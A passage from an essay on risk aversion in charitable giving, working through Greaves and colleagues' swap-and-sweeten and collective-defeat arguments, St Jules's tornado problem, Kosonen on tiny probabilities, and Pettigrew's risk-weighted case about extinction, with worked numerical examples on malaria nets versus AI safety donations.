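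The modelling was poor even by risk-neutral standards, under which a small error in the odds can turn a good bet into a bad one. If the true chance of winning Cowen's game were 49% instead of 51%, 20 rounds would lower the expected value by about a third instead of raising it by about half. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, written after the collapse, Constantin didn't want to give up calculated risks or the use of probabilities, though she discusses another critic, Vipul Naik, who blamed a wider culture of pushing young effective altruists towards risk.

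None of this answers Cowen's original question, because his game has no customers to defraud and no odds to get wrong. Risk neutrality still implies playing 20 rounds, which would almost certainly destroy everything, and a critic can fairly call a rule with this consequence suspect even if nobody ever acts on it. Bankman-Fried's reply about an enormously valuable existence describes the one case in 700,000 that goes well. He restates the expected-value calculation but gives people who doubt it no reason to trust it.

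A donor can reject the game and still fund grants that will probably fail. If her utility is the square root of the world's total good, one round is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the world alone, and she would refuse to play unless the chance of winning were above 71%. She would still regard the foundation's sure 500 lives and its 10% chance of 5,000 as practically equal. But she must accept that the second Earth adds only 41% as much utility as the first, although its people are just as numerous and happy. A donor who finds that unacceptable could follow Buchak and give the loss of everything more weight than its 49% probability, though she too would no longer be ranking options by expected value alone.

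## Evie's $1,000: malaria nets or extinction risk

Evie has $1,000 to give away. She is convinced that work to prevent human extinction does more expected good per dollar than anything else she could fund, because preventing extinction would be so valuable. She also thinks her donation has only a tiny chance, perhaps one in a trillion trillion, of affecting whether humanity survives. Her alternative is a global health charity, which offers a much better chance of doing a much smaller amount of good. Greaves and colleagues, who devised the example, report that many people prefer the health charity even if they accept that extinction work has the higher expected value. When pressed, many of them say that extinction work is too risky.

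A second invented donor, Mustafa, is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out mosquito nets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks nets are slightly better in expectation, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good overall in the long run. If he gives his whole $1,000 to one charity, there is a 50% chance that he achieves nothing. If he splits the money and the charities' outcomes are independent, that chance falls to 25%. He splits the money, although this lowers the expected good.

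Both choices make sense for a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes herself. Caution about the state of the world doesn't support either of them, though both look like ordinary prudence.

### What the two donors are avoiding

Suppose that $1,000 spent on nets saves one life if nets work, and that $1,000 spent on deworming does 90% as much good if deworming works. In expectation, giving everything to nets then saves 0.5 lives, and an even split does as much good as saving 0.475 lives. To represent Mustafa's caution, let his utility be the square root of the good he adds.

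Nets alone give him an expected utility of 0.5 × √1, or 0.5. The split has four equally likely results, worth 0, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.95 lives, and the average of their square roots is 0.588. Squaring these figures converts them back into lives, so he values the gift to nets as highly as a guaranteed 0.25 of a life, and the split as highly as a guaranteed 0.35. He would still prefer an even split if deworming did only 42% as much good as nets, even though splitting would then reduce the expected good by 29%.

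A donor who disliked risk in the world's total good would care very little about the difference in spread. With logarithmic utility and a world of 8 billion people, the narrower spread is worth less than a hundred-billionth of a life to her, while splitting the donation loses a fortieth of a life.

At odds of one in a trillion trillion, Evie's grant would save less than a hundred-trillionth of a life in expectation if she counted only the 8 billion people now alive. For it to match the half a life she could expect to save with nets, at least 5 × 10²³ lives would have to be at stake, so she must be counting an immense number of future people. (The odds are illustrative and don't show what real AI safety grants achieve.) If Evie shared Mustafa's square-root utility, she would fund extinction work only if at least 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ lives were at stake, but risk aversion about the world's total would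 not raise the threshold this way.

She might say instead that she ignores tiny probabilities. This explanation also depends on judging the grant by her own effect because, as Greaves and colleagues point out, the tiny probability is the chance that she makes a difference, not the chance of extinction.

Mustafa can lower his risk of achieving nothing by spreading his money, but Evie would almost certainly achieve nothing even if she made a billion grants at her odds.

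### Swap and sweeten

Wanting to make a difference can lead to odd preferences even when nothing is uncertain. Greaves and colleagues imagine Jon, who is about to help after a landslide. In a severe landslide he would save six people and 14 would die. In a mild one he would save two and one would die. If he always prefers to make a bigger difference, he must hope for the severe landslide. This preference can't lead him to act wrongly, because he can't control the landslide and will help either way. But under uncertainty, a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes can choose the worse of two options.

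Their example, "Swap and sweeten", uses a fair coin. The table gives the value of the world under each option, followed by the difference from doing nothing. The extra amount x is greater than zero.

| Option | World, heads | World, tails | Difference, heads | Difference, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | +(20 + x) |

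A and C each give a 50% chance of a world worth 10 and a 50% chance of a world worth 20. C only swaps which side of the coin goes with which world, and that doesn't matter to anyone who cares only about how good the world is. B adds a sweetener to C, making the world better by x if the coin lands tails. If A is as good as C, and B is better than C, then B is better than A.

In other words, B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Both options are certain to produce a world worth at least 10, and both have a 50% chance of producing one worth at least 20, but only B has any chance of reaching 20 + x.

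A donor who is averse to risk in her own difference looks at the two right-hand columns. A adds 10 for certain, while B adds either nothing or slightly more than 20. If x is small enough, she prefers A. With square-root utility, A is worth √10, or about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x). She chooses A whenever

√10 > ½ × √(20 + x)

Doubling and squaring both sides gives 40 > 20 + x, so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, she chooses an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20 over an even chance of one worth 10 or 39.

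In their 2022 working paper, Greaves and colleagues give this limit as 2.5. That figure is wrong for the table above but correct for the version Greaves presented in a talk, in which B also adds x if the coin lands heads.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that the preference for A can't come from pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better. They also argue for this conclusion by considering groups of donors who all play safe. They leave open whether morality includes more than benevolence, so they don't say that the preference is always wrong.

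### How often a cautious donor picks a dominated option

Swap and sweeten depends on a narrow range of values. B dominates A only if the world without the donor is better on heads than on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + x. If doing nothing gave a world worth 9 on heads instead of 10, B would leave the world at 9 on heads, whereas A would guarantee at least 10, so B would no longer dominate A. One counterexample is enough to show that a preference isn't purely benevolent, but it doesn't show that Mustafa or Evie has chosen a dominated option. A donor could follow her aversion in general and make an exception whenever she noticed dominance.

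That exception might apply more often than she expects. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that, under plausible conditions, uncertainty about the rest of the world lets stochastic dominance replace much ordinary expected-value reasoning. Suppose one grant saves a life for certain and another has a 10% chance of saving 20. If the value of everything else is known, neither dominates. But suppose the rest of the world is typically 20 lives better or worse than its central estimate, for reasons unrelated to either grant, and larger surprises are exponentially rarer. The long shot then dominates, because it gives a better chance of reaching every level of total value. The sure grant raises total value to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The long shot works only one time in ten, but it can make up a shortfall of up to 20 lives, and a shortfall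 in that range is more than ten times as likely as one of a life or less.

In the same model, Evie's extinction grant could dominate the nets only if the rest of the world's value were uncertain by at least 5 × 10²³ lives. Someone who believes in a future as large as Evie does may well be that uncertain. But the model doesn't settle her choice, because it assumes that the grant's effect is independent of how the rest of the world fares, and extinction work makes a difference only where humanity would otherwise have died out.

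Evie might also object to guesswork rather than long odds, since nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing extinction. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that the dominance argument has no direct equivalent against donors who are averse to ambiguity about the difference they make. Their argument about groups still applies to them.

### The case for caring about one's own difference

One defence is that donors know far more about their own effect than about the total good in the world. Evie can roughly estimate how much good $1,000 of nets will add, but she has no idea how much the world will contain afterwards. So even if she cares only about the total, she might do best by choosing an improvement she can see is likely. Similarly, parents who value all children equally may do more good by looking after their own, whose needs they know best.

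How cautious a donor should be depends on the total, including what was there before her gift. Suppose a town needs 100 doses of vaccine to stop an outbreak, and a donor can provide either five doses for certain or a small chance of 90. She should choose the certain five if the town already has 95, but the chance of 90 if it has only ten. A donor who ignores what the town already has can't tell these cases apart. If she does take the rest of the world into account, her gift is usually so small by comparison that she should be close to risk-neutral.

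Another defence is that it matters morally to be the actual cause of something good. If the donor chooses B and the coin lands heads, the world is worth 10, but she has contributed nothing to it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out how much actual results affect people's moral judgements. People blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than an equally reckless one who gets home safely. If results matter for blame, they may matter for credit too, which would give a donor a moral reason to avoid a gift that will probably achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues allow that something like a person's direct causal role might matter morally, and connect it with Bernard Williams's idea of integrity.

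Taken alone, this defence would also excuse Jacinta, who jumped into the pond ahead of a better rescuer. Its supporters can avoid that by saying that it matters that somebody does the good, whoever it is. They can also attribute the desire for meaning to a community instead of an individual. Suppose humanity devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen. That would waste much goodwill and shared effort, and an observer could regret it without thinking about the meaning of his own life. Similarly, if a foundation moved millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects that it thought had a 1% chance of being sentient, people might object because the money had almost certainly helped nobody, not because of their own part in it.

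I find this the most persuasive defence, but it doesn't help Evie much.

A whole community's work on extinction risk is far more likely to make a difference than Evie's $1,000, so risk aversion about the community's work as a whole need not favour nets. Greaves and colleagues, discussing a similar proposal, also ask why the relevant group shouldn't include everyone. They suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary benevolence.

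Some defenders hold that improvement is valuable in itself. Of two lives with the same total happiness, many people prefer the one that starts badly and gets better. If improvement also matters in this way for the world, even a purely benevolent donor should care about change as well as the final total, and might reasonably want to be fairly sure of some improvement. But a life gets better relative to its own past, while a donor's difference is measured against what would have happened if she had done nothing. The two comparisons are the same only if the world would have stayed as it was without her.

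Greaves and colleagues' own, sympathetic explanation is that people want their lives to be meaningful. Somebody whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant with her life. If she instead spends the money on reducing extinction risk and it makes no difference, her sacrifice was, in a clear sense, for nothing. They don't think this explains every such choice, since some donors doubt the expected-value estimates and others feel that compassion or justice gives them a stronger reason to help the poor.

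They doubt that the wish for meaning justifies caution for a donor who finds meaning in being benevolent. Once she sees that her caution conflicts with benevolence, acting cautiously should no longer make her life more meaningful by her own standard. This reply has less force against a donor who openly wants both to help others and to have achieved something herself. She isn't confused, though she can't describe her choice as simply doing the most good.

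### The tornado problem

All of this assumes that "doing nothing" is a sensible baseline. Greaves and colleagues accept that assumption only for the sake of argument. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects to it, though he sympathizes a good deal with donors like Evie. He argues that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to give inaction a special status, and that giving it one can rule out almost any action.

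His example relies on the butterfly effect, by which a trivial act can change the weather much later. Acting and not acting are equally likely to lead to a tornado, but in different circumstances.

| | State a (50%) | State b (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Act | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |
| Difference made by acting | +1 | −1 |

The two options give the world the same prospects. Yet a donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes prefers to do nothing, because acting might make things worse, while doing nothing makes no difference by definition. She would still do nothing if acting also brought a small guaranteed benefit. If she counts losses twice as heavily as gains and a tornado does 1,000 units of harm, for example, that benefit would have to exceed 333 units before she would act.

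Real acts have many unpredictable effects over a long period, even if they don't have a 50% chance of causing a tornado, and some of these effects could be much larger than the intended one. Buying mosquito nets changes who meets whom, what people eat and how many wild animals live nearby. The good and bad surprises are equally likely, but they don't cancel out for Evie because she gives the bad ones more weight. If she applied this attitude consistently, she might have to keep her $1,000.

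The baseline also makes it hard to justify changing anybody's plans. Suppose another donor is about to fund a project that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A donor who counts losses double would never fund it herself. She could persuade the other donor to choose a project that does 5 units of good for certain. Compared with staying silent, this would leave the world 95 units worse off if the original project would have done good, and 105 units better off if it would have done harm. She counts the loss of 95 as 190, which outweighs the gain, so she stays silent. St Jules notes that the same reasoning can keep her from reconsidering her own standing donations, if she treats continuing them as the default.

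### Repairs and what they cost

One of St Jules's repairs replaces the square root with an S-shaped function, such as the arctangent, which flattens out for large losses as well as large gains. Equal chances of gaining and losing the same amount then cancel out, so the tornado is no longer a reason not to act. Evie can still choose the nets, because even an astronomical benefit has limited value to her.

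The donor loses much of her caution about harm, however, because a catastrophe she caused would also have only limited weight. She still measures every outcome against doing nothing, and the problem in Swap and sweeten gets worse. If she takes the arctangent of the values in that table, A is worth 1.47 and B can never be worth more than 0.79, so she would reject B however large x became.

Another repair, statewise sorting, keeps the original function but changes which outcomes the donor compares. It lists each option's outcomes from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best. In the tornado case, both lists are 0 and 1, so acting makes no difference and any small benefit justifies it. In Swap and sweeten, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A's differences are 10 and 10, and B's are 10 and 10 + x, so she prefers B. This method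 never selects a stochastically dominated option.

St Jules admits that sorting gives up part of what made the original view attractive. The donor wanted to know what she would change in whichever state turned out to be real, but sorting may compare heads under one option with tails under another. Sorting also makes her choice depend on the welfare of people and animals she can't affect. If uncertainty about their welfare is wide enough for extinction work to dominate the nets, she has to fund extinction work. She could leave unaffected beings out of the calculation, but then she might choose dominated options again.

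She could also stop using inaction as the baseline and compare every option with every other. St Jules considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble looks slightly worse when compared with the sure option. But the sure option, compared with the gamble, risks losing 999,999 lives, and a steeply risk-averse function can magnify that loss enormously. Adding up the comparisons can therefore favour the gamble more strongly than risk neutrality does. A donor who adopted this fix to defend giving to nets might find that it favours extinction work instead.

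Another possible baseline is an option picked at random from those available. Whether one charity beats another could then depend on whether a third is on the list, and on how finely the donor divides her options. For example, pressing a button with the left or right hand might count as one option or two. St Jules raised a further difficulty in a comment in April 2026. If the random option is made up of tiny random actions, such as small muscle movements and fractions of a second of thought, almost all of them achieve nothing, so the baseline is in practice the same as doing nothing.

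## Rio and Renzo: when every donor plays safe

Swap and sweeten involves one donor and a rather contrived coin. Greaves and colleagues have another argument against donors who are risk-averse about the difference they make. It concerns what happens when several such donors give at the same time.

Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does a small harm, equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either nobody or four people, with equal chances. The donors' gambles are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both choose Risky, one saves four people and the other saves nobody. The table gives the total good done, in lives.

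| | Rio does nothing | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzo does nothing | 0 | 2 − x | 0 or 4 |
| Renzo chooses Safe | 2 − x | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 0 or 4 | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

(The working paper prints the middle entry as 44 − 2x, which is a misprint.)

Suppose each donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives he saves himself. Risky then has an expected utility of ½ × √4 = 1, the same as saving one life for certain. Safe has a higher expected utility than Risky whenever x is below 1. At x = 0.9, both donors choose Safe and together do 2.2 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four people however the gambles turned out. This is called collective defeat, because each donor follows his own preferences and together they produce a worse result than one they could have achieved.

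The example also works without the harm x. In an earlier version, which Greaves and colleagues presented in a talk, the safe project saves two people and the gamble saves either nobody or five. Two cautious donors save four people, but they would have been sure of saving five if both had gambled.

Even if Renzo promised to gamble and Rio believed him, Rio would still play safe, because he would be comparing a certain gain of 1.1 lives with an even chance of adding nothing or four. Only a binding contract would change his mind. Suppose the contract commits both of them to gamble, and Renzo will play safe if Rio doesn't sign. If Rio refuses and gives nothing, the total is 1.1 lives. If he signs, it is four, so signing adds 2.9 lives for certain. He would sign, and then wish he could break the contract. Two donors who cared only about the total would need no contract, because once one of them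 gambled, the other could make four rescues certain by gambling too.

### Blaming the preferences

Well-meaning people often get in each other's way, so a bad joint result doesn't prove that anyone lacked benevolence. Greaves and colleagues therefore define a narrower failure, strong collective defeat of goodness, using two technical ideas. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each person prefers to keep their own choice, given what the others chose. One combination statewise dominates another if its result is at least as good however the uncertain events turn out, and better in at least one possible case.

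A group's preferences exhibit strong collective defeat if the group could face a decision where everyone agrees about the probabilities of the uncertain events and some other combination of choices statewise dominates each Nash equilibrium. Rio and Renzo's preferences meet this definition. Each donor prefers Safe whatever the other does, so their only equilibrium is for both to play safe, but gambling together beats that by 2x in every case.

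Strong collective defeat is impossible among people who maximise expected utility with the same utility function and the same probabilities. The proof is short:

1. Because they share both, they all assign the same expected utility to any combination of choices. Let A be a combination with the highest expected utility available.
2. Suppose everybody except one person plays their part in A. If that person does something else, the result is a different combination, whose expected utility cannot be higher than A's. The person has no reason to switch. This is true of everyone, so A is a Nash equilibrium.
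3. If another combination statewise dominated A, it would be at least as good in every case and better in some case with a positive probability. Its expected utility would then be higher than A's, which contradicts step 1.

So at least one equilibrium is undominated. The proof doesn't require risk neutrality, so it also covers donors who are averse to risk in the world's total good, provided they share one utility function. It doesn't cover Rio and Renzo, because they apply the same square root to different quantities. When Rio's gamble pays off and Renzo's fails, Rio's utility is 2 and Renzo's is 0.

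Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to risk in the difference one makes is not truly benevolent, because it exhibits strong collective defeat and truly benevolent preferences cannot. The example shows that this aversion does exhibit it, so a critic has to dispute the claim about benevolence. One might suspect that they defined strong collective defeat so that ordinary benevolence would not exhibit it.

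They answer that ordinary benevolence fails only when something else has gone wrong. Douglas and Gustav want to meet for lunch but go to different restaurants because each has a false belief about where the other is going. Malin and Jill both prefer curry, but each correctly expects the other to go for pizza, so they meet over pizza. They could have avoided this by talking beforehand. Thomas and Lél both go to the worse restaurant because they disagree about what will happen if one of them goes to a particular restaurant alone. Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs, no disagreement about the odds and nothing useful to tell each other, so only their preferences can explain the failure.

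A harder case for the argument involves Hong and Liu, who both care only about the total number of lives saved. Hong is risk-averse about that total, while Liu is risk-neutral. The table uses small numbers where Greaves and colleagues use letters. Where it gives two figures, a fair coin flip determines which applies.

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
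| Hong does B | 98 | 49 or 149 |

Liu prefers B whatever Hong does, because it raises the average by one life. If Hong's utility is the square root of the total, Hong prefers B too, because it narrows the spread while lowering the average only slightly. They end up with 49 or 149 when they could have had 50 or 150. So two donors who are entirely focused on the world can suffer strong collective defeat just because one is more cautious than the other, and real donors surely differ in this way.

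Greaves and colleagues suggest two ways to handle Hong and Liu's case. Perhaps benevolence requires one particular degree of risk aversion, in which case Hong or Liu is not fully benevolent. Or the definition could exclude such cases, much as it already excludes disagreements about probability. This exclusion looks a little convenient, but the two pairs do differ. Hong and Liu could solve their problem by agreeing on how cautious to be about the total, whereas Rio and Renzo's problem is caused by the attitudes they already share.

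A sceptic can also object that neither donor controls the other. Greaves raised this doubt herself in her talk, saying that the result would be better if both acted differently, but that no single person can bring that about. This weakens the argument from collective defeat, though not the one from stochastic dominance, which involves only one donor. Still, either donor could improve matters alone. If Renzo plays safe and x is 0.9, Rio can raise the expected total from 2.2 lives to 3.1 by gambling. Greaves and her colleagues reply that benevolence is a virtue because benevolent people normally make things go better, and that this should remain true when many people are benevolent. They think the argument is sound, though they don't call it watertight.

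### Two urns

Unlike Swap and sweeten, the collective argument also applies to donors who are averse to ambiguity about the difference they each make. Greaves and colleagues show this with the two earlier urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball from each. Bussaba and Rochana each pick an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves ten lives, and a win on the unknown urn does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives.

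Suppose the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. Bussaba's expected gain from it is then between 4.2 and 6.3 lives. If she puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower figure, she values the bet at about 4.7 lives, less than the 5 she expects from the known urn. Rochana reasons the same way about red. Both choose the known urn, exactly one of them wins, and ten people live. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have been certain to save 10.5 lives.

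The ambiguity exists only from each woman's point of view. If both bet on the unknown urn, the total doesn't depend on what the urn contains. A donor who disliked ambiguity in the total would therefore tend to bet on that urn if the other did.

### Ten thousand donors

Perfectly opposed gambles are rare in philanthropy, but many independent ones can have nearly the same effect. Suppose 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. Under the square-root rule, a donor values the gamble at 0.02 of a life, so all 10,000 play safe and save 10,000 people.

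If they all gambled instead, about 100 of them would succeed. The expected total is 20,000 lives, and the standard deviation is:

√10,000 × 200 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1,990

The gamblers would do worse than the cautious donors only if they had fewer than 50 successes, about five standard deviations below the average. The chance of that is roughly one in a hundred million. About 9,900 of the gamblers would achieve nothing themselves, and this prospect puts each of them off.

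The gamblers will almost certainly do better, but gambling does not strictly dominate playing safe, because all 10,000 gambles could fail. The advantage would be certain, as in the two-donor case, only if the gambles worked like a raffle in which exactly 100 of the 10,000 tickets win. Even near-certainty requires the gambles to be close to independent, as with a foundation's many grants. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the standard deviation would be about 63,000 lives, and the gamblers could no longer rely on doing better.

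Donors can sometimes avoid the problem without changing their attitudes to risk. They can pay into a common fund that spreads each gift over all 10,000 projects. If each project's benefit grows in proportion to its funding, each donor then adds about two lives, give or take 0.2. Even a very cautious donor would prefer that to one life for certain. The fund doesn't help if extra money raises a project's chance of success but not the size of its benefit. Each donor's gift then buys a slightly better chance of a large success, so she still faces a long shot.

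### A million gifts to AI safety

Money for AI safety mostly works in that second way, because the donors share one outcome. If $500 million spent on AI safety lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one basis point, then a million people who each give $1,000 provide $1 billion and lower it by two. Each gift has about one chance in 5 billion of averting the catastrophe, but together they have one chance in 5,000.

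Two basis points are worth about 1.6 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. If the same million donors bought mosquito nets at $2,000 per life saved, they would save 500,000 people. On these numbers, a risk-neutral donor prefers AI safety. But 4,999 times out of 5,000, giving to AI safety would have averted nothing, while the nets would still have saved half a million people. Donors who cautiously choose nets over AI safety can therefore be almost sure that they have done better, whereas the 10,000 cautious donors could be almost sure that they had done worse by playing safe.

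Spreading the money over different projects would make the two-basis-point cut more dependable, but the pooled gift would still be a long shot.

So if one accepts the claim about benevolence, the argument shows that the cautious attitude is not purely benevolent, since a single possible case of strong collective defeat is enough. It does not show that cautious AI donors are making the same kind of collective mistake as Rio and Renzo, because the AI donors' gambles don't offset one another. Evie could accept that her attitude is not purely benevolent and still point out that a million people who share it will probably do more good with nets than they would have done by funding AI safety.

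### Donors who each ignore a tiny chance

The philosopher Petra Kosonen makes a parallel argument about donors who treat very small probabilities as zero. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she considers a donor who sees three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, it doesn't happen whatever the donor does, or the donor's action determines whether it happens. The chance of the third is tiny, so the donor ignores it and keeps the money.

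In Kosonen's counterexample, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many operators could each launch a defence system at a small cost, but each system has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. As an illustration, suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with one chance in 20,000. If every operator launches, the chance of at least one hit is about 99.3%. If every operator ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody launches and the asteroid almost certainly strikes Earth. Knowing that the others will launch would not persuade a hesitant operator, because her own system would then be even less likely to make a difference.

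She thinks this creates a dilemma for the view. To give the right answer about the asteroid, it must somehow take into account what other people can do. But then it must also count what everybody working on existential risk can do together, and their combined chance of making a difference is plausibly too large to ignore. If the view can't give the right answer about the asteroid, it is much less plausible. Either way, she concludes, donors need not worry that their own chance of making a difference is too small.

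How far this helps AI safety depends on how small a probability has to be before the donor ignores it. *Summary*, a blog post about Kosonen's working paper, reports her estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. She intends this estimate to be conservative, and it assumes that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that the money removes a hundredth of that risk. One in 100,000 is below the threshold of one in 10,000 proposed by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, but above Condorcet's threshold of one in 144,768. At $500 million per basis point of risk reduction, $1 billion would cut the risk by one in 5,000, which is above both thresholds.

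Kosonen's donor gives the group's chance of success full weight once it clears the threshold. A donor who is averse to risk in what her group achieves continues to give it less than full weight, and one chance in 5,000 still looks poor to her. Pooling therefore increases the appeal of long shots much more for a donor who ignores tiny probabilities than for one who dislikes risk.

A comment on *Summary* questions whether a donor should consider the group's chance at all. The commenter argues that she can choose only what she does herself, not what a million strangers do. A utilitarian who ranks acts by their consequences seems to have no reason to consider the probability that a million people would make a difference if they all gave. Rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that would work best if everybody followed them, could provide a reason, but the commenter doesn't see why she should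 care about the effects of a rule that others won't follow. Evidential decision theory could provide another, because it lets a donor treat her own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. The commenter doubts that this changes much unless the universe contains a vast number of such people.

These are fair objections to counting the group's chance, but the asteroid still hits if every donor plays safe. A donor who accepts the commenter's argument can still find another reason to stop ignoring tiny probabilities, and nothing in the argument supports continuing to ignore them.

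### Which group counts

Rio and Renzo could also avoid their problem by being averse to risk in the difference they make together. Compared with both doing nothing, gambling together adds four lives for certain, and playing safe together adds 4 − 2x, so they would gamble. Greaves and colleagues note that strong collective defeat cannot occur within a group whose members think this way. This follows from the proof, because the members now share a utility function.

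It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. Suppose all 10,000 donors in the earlier example take advice from one organisation, which is as cautious about its own results as they are about theirs. It would recommend the gambles, because it can expect to save about 20,000 people with little risk of doing badly. Every donor would reject the advice, even though neither they nor the organisation had misunderstood anything about the projects.

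Whether AI safety beats nets can depend on the choice of group. The table applies the square-root rule to groups of different sizes whose members each give $1,000. Nets save one life for every $2,000, and every $500 million still buys one basis point. The last column gives the number of present and future lives that would have to be at stake for the group to prefer AI safety to nets.

| Donors in the group | Total given | Chance of averting the catastrophe | Lives that must be at stake |
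|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1 in 5 billion | 12.5 quintillion |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 5 million | 12.5 quadrillion |
| 1 million | $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 12.5 trillion |
| 100 million | $100 billion | 1 in 50 | 125 billion |

We can compare the last column with Kosonen's figures for the size of the future. With 11 billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years, about 12 trillion more people will live if humanity lasts another 87,000 years, and about 140 trillion if it lasts another million. A group of a million donors would be nearly indifferent between nets and AI safety on the shorter estimate and would fund AI safety on the longer one. A lone donor would choose nets on both. The table overstates how much the largest group could lower the risk, because the price of doing so would surely rise long before donors had spent $100 billion. Even so, the cause a donor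 chooses for her $1,000 depends on which other donors she counts as part of her group.

Collective defeat can still occur when donors care about what their group achieves. Suppose Rio and Renzo are two foundations, each with a thousand members who care about what their own foundation achieves. Both foundations play safe, and together they are certain to do worse than if both had taken the risk, just as the two men were.

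Economists have found something similar in the choices of a single person. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) discusses a classic experiment in which people make two decisions at the same time. In one, they choose between a sure gain of $2.40 and a 25% chance of winning $10. In the other, they choose between a sure loss of $7.50 and a 75% chance of losing $10. Many people take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of ending up $2.40 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $7.60 behind. The two options they turned down would together give the same odds but leave them ten cents better off in either case. People miss this because they judge each decision separately, which economists call bracketing.

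*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves, within its own model, that anyone who always respects dominance cannot bracket their decisions (evaluate them in separate groups) in any meaningful way, even if the brackets are large. The theorem concerns one person's money, so it is only suggestive about donors, but it fits the case of the two foundations. If some altruists are left outside a group, they and the group can still undermine each other's aims.

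Widening the group to include everyone is not enough to get back to ordinary benevolence, though Greaves and colleagues suspect that it leads there. Humanity could still be averse to risk in what its combined efforts add, compared with a world in which nobody tried to do any good. If it were, it would still choose the dominated option when put in the lone donor's place in Swap and sweeten. To avoid that, it would have to stop comparing the result with doing nothing and consider only how good the world turns out to be.

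## Paying for survival or for a painless end: risk aversion about the world

A donor who cares only about how good the world turns out to be can still be risk-averse about it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that this risk aversion could lead her to pay to hasten human extinction rather than to prevent it, because survival carries a small risk of a future worse than extinction.

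Pettigrew imagines a philanthropist with a large sum of money and two charities to choose from. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and to make future lives better. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The philanthropist counts only human pleasure and pain, and one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. Pettigrew considers four possible futures.

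| Future | Value | Chance with no gift |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: brief and very happy, or long and mediocre | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each gift changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. (Pettigrew writes one in 10,000 in his text but uses the smaller figure in his formulas.) A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance from 1% to 0.999%, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it to 1.001%. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore raises the chance of the long happy future by about one in 10 billion, and that of the long miserable one by about one in a trillion.

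For a risk-neutral donor, that gift is worth about a billion happy years. Saving a hundred young children for certain would add only about 7,000 years of life, so she funds survival.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Risk-weighted expected utility, the theory that Buchak defends, can give a different answer. One way to calculate an ordinary expected value is to start with the worst outcome, which the donor is sure to do at least as well as, and then add each improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Buchak's theory changes only the multiplier:

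REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on, and p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement gets less weight than its probability, and much less if it is unlikely.

Buchak's example is a trip to the beach. There is a 20% chance of cold weather (worth 2), a 40% chance of warm weather (worth 3) and a 40% chance of hot weather (worth 6). The chance of at least warm weather is 80%, so the expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

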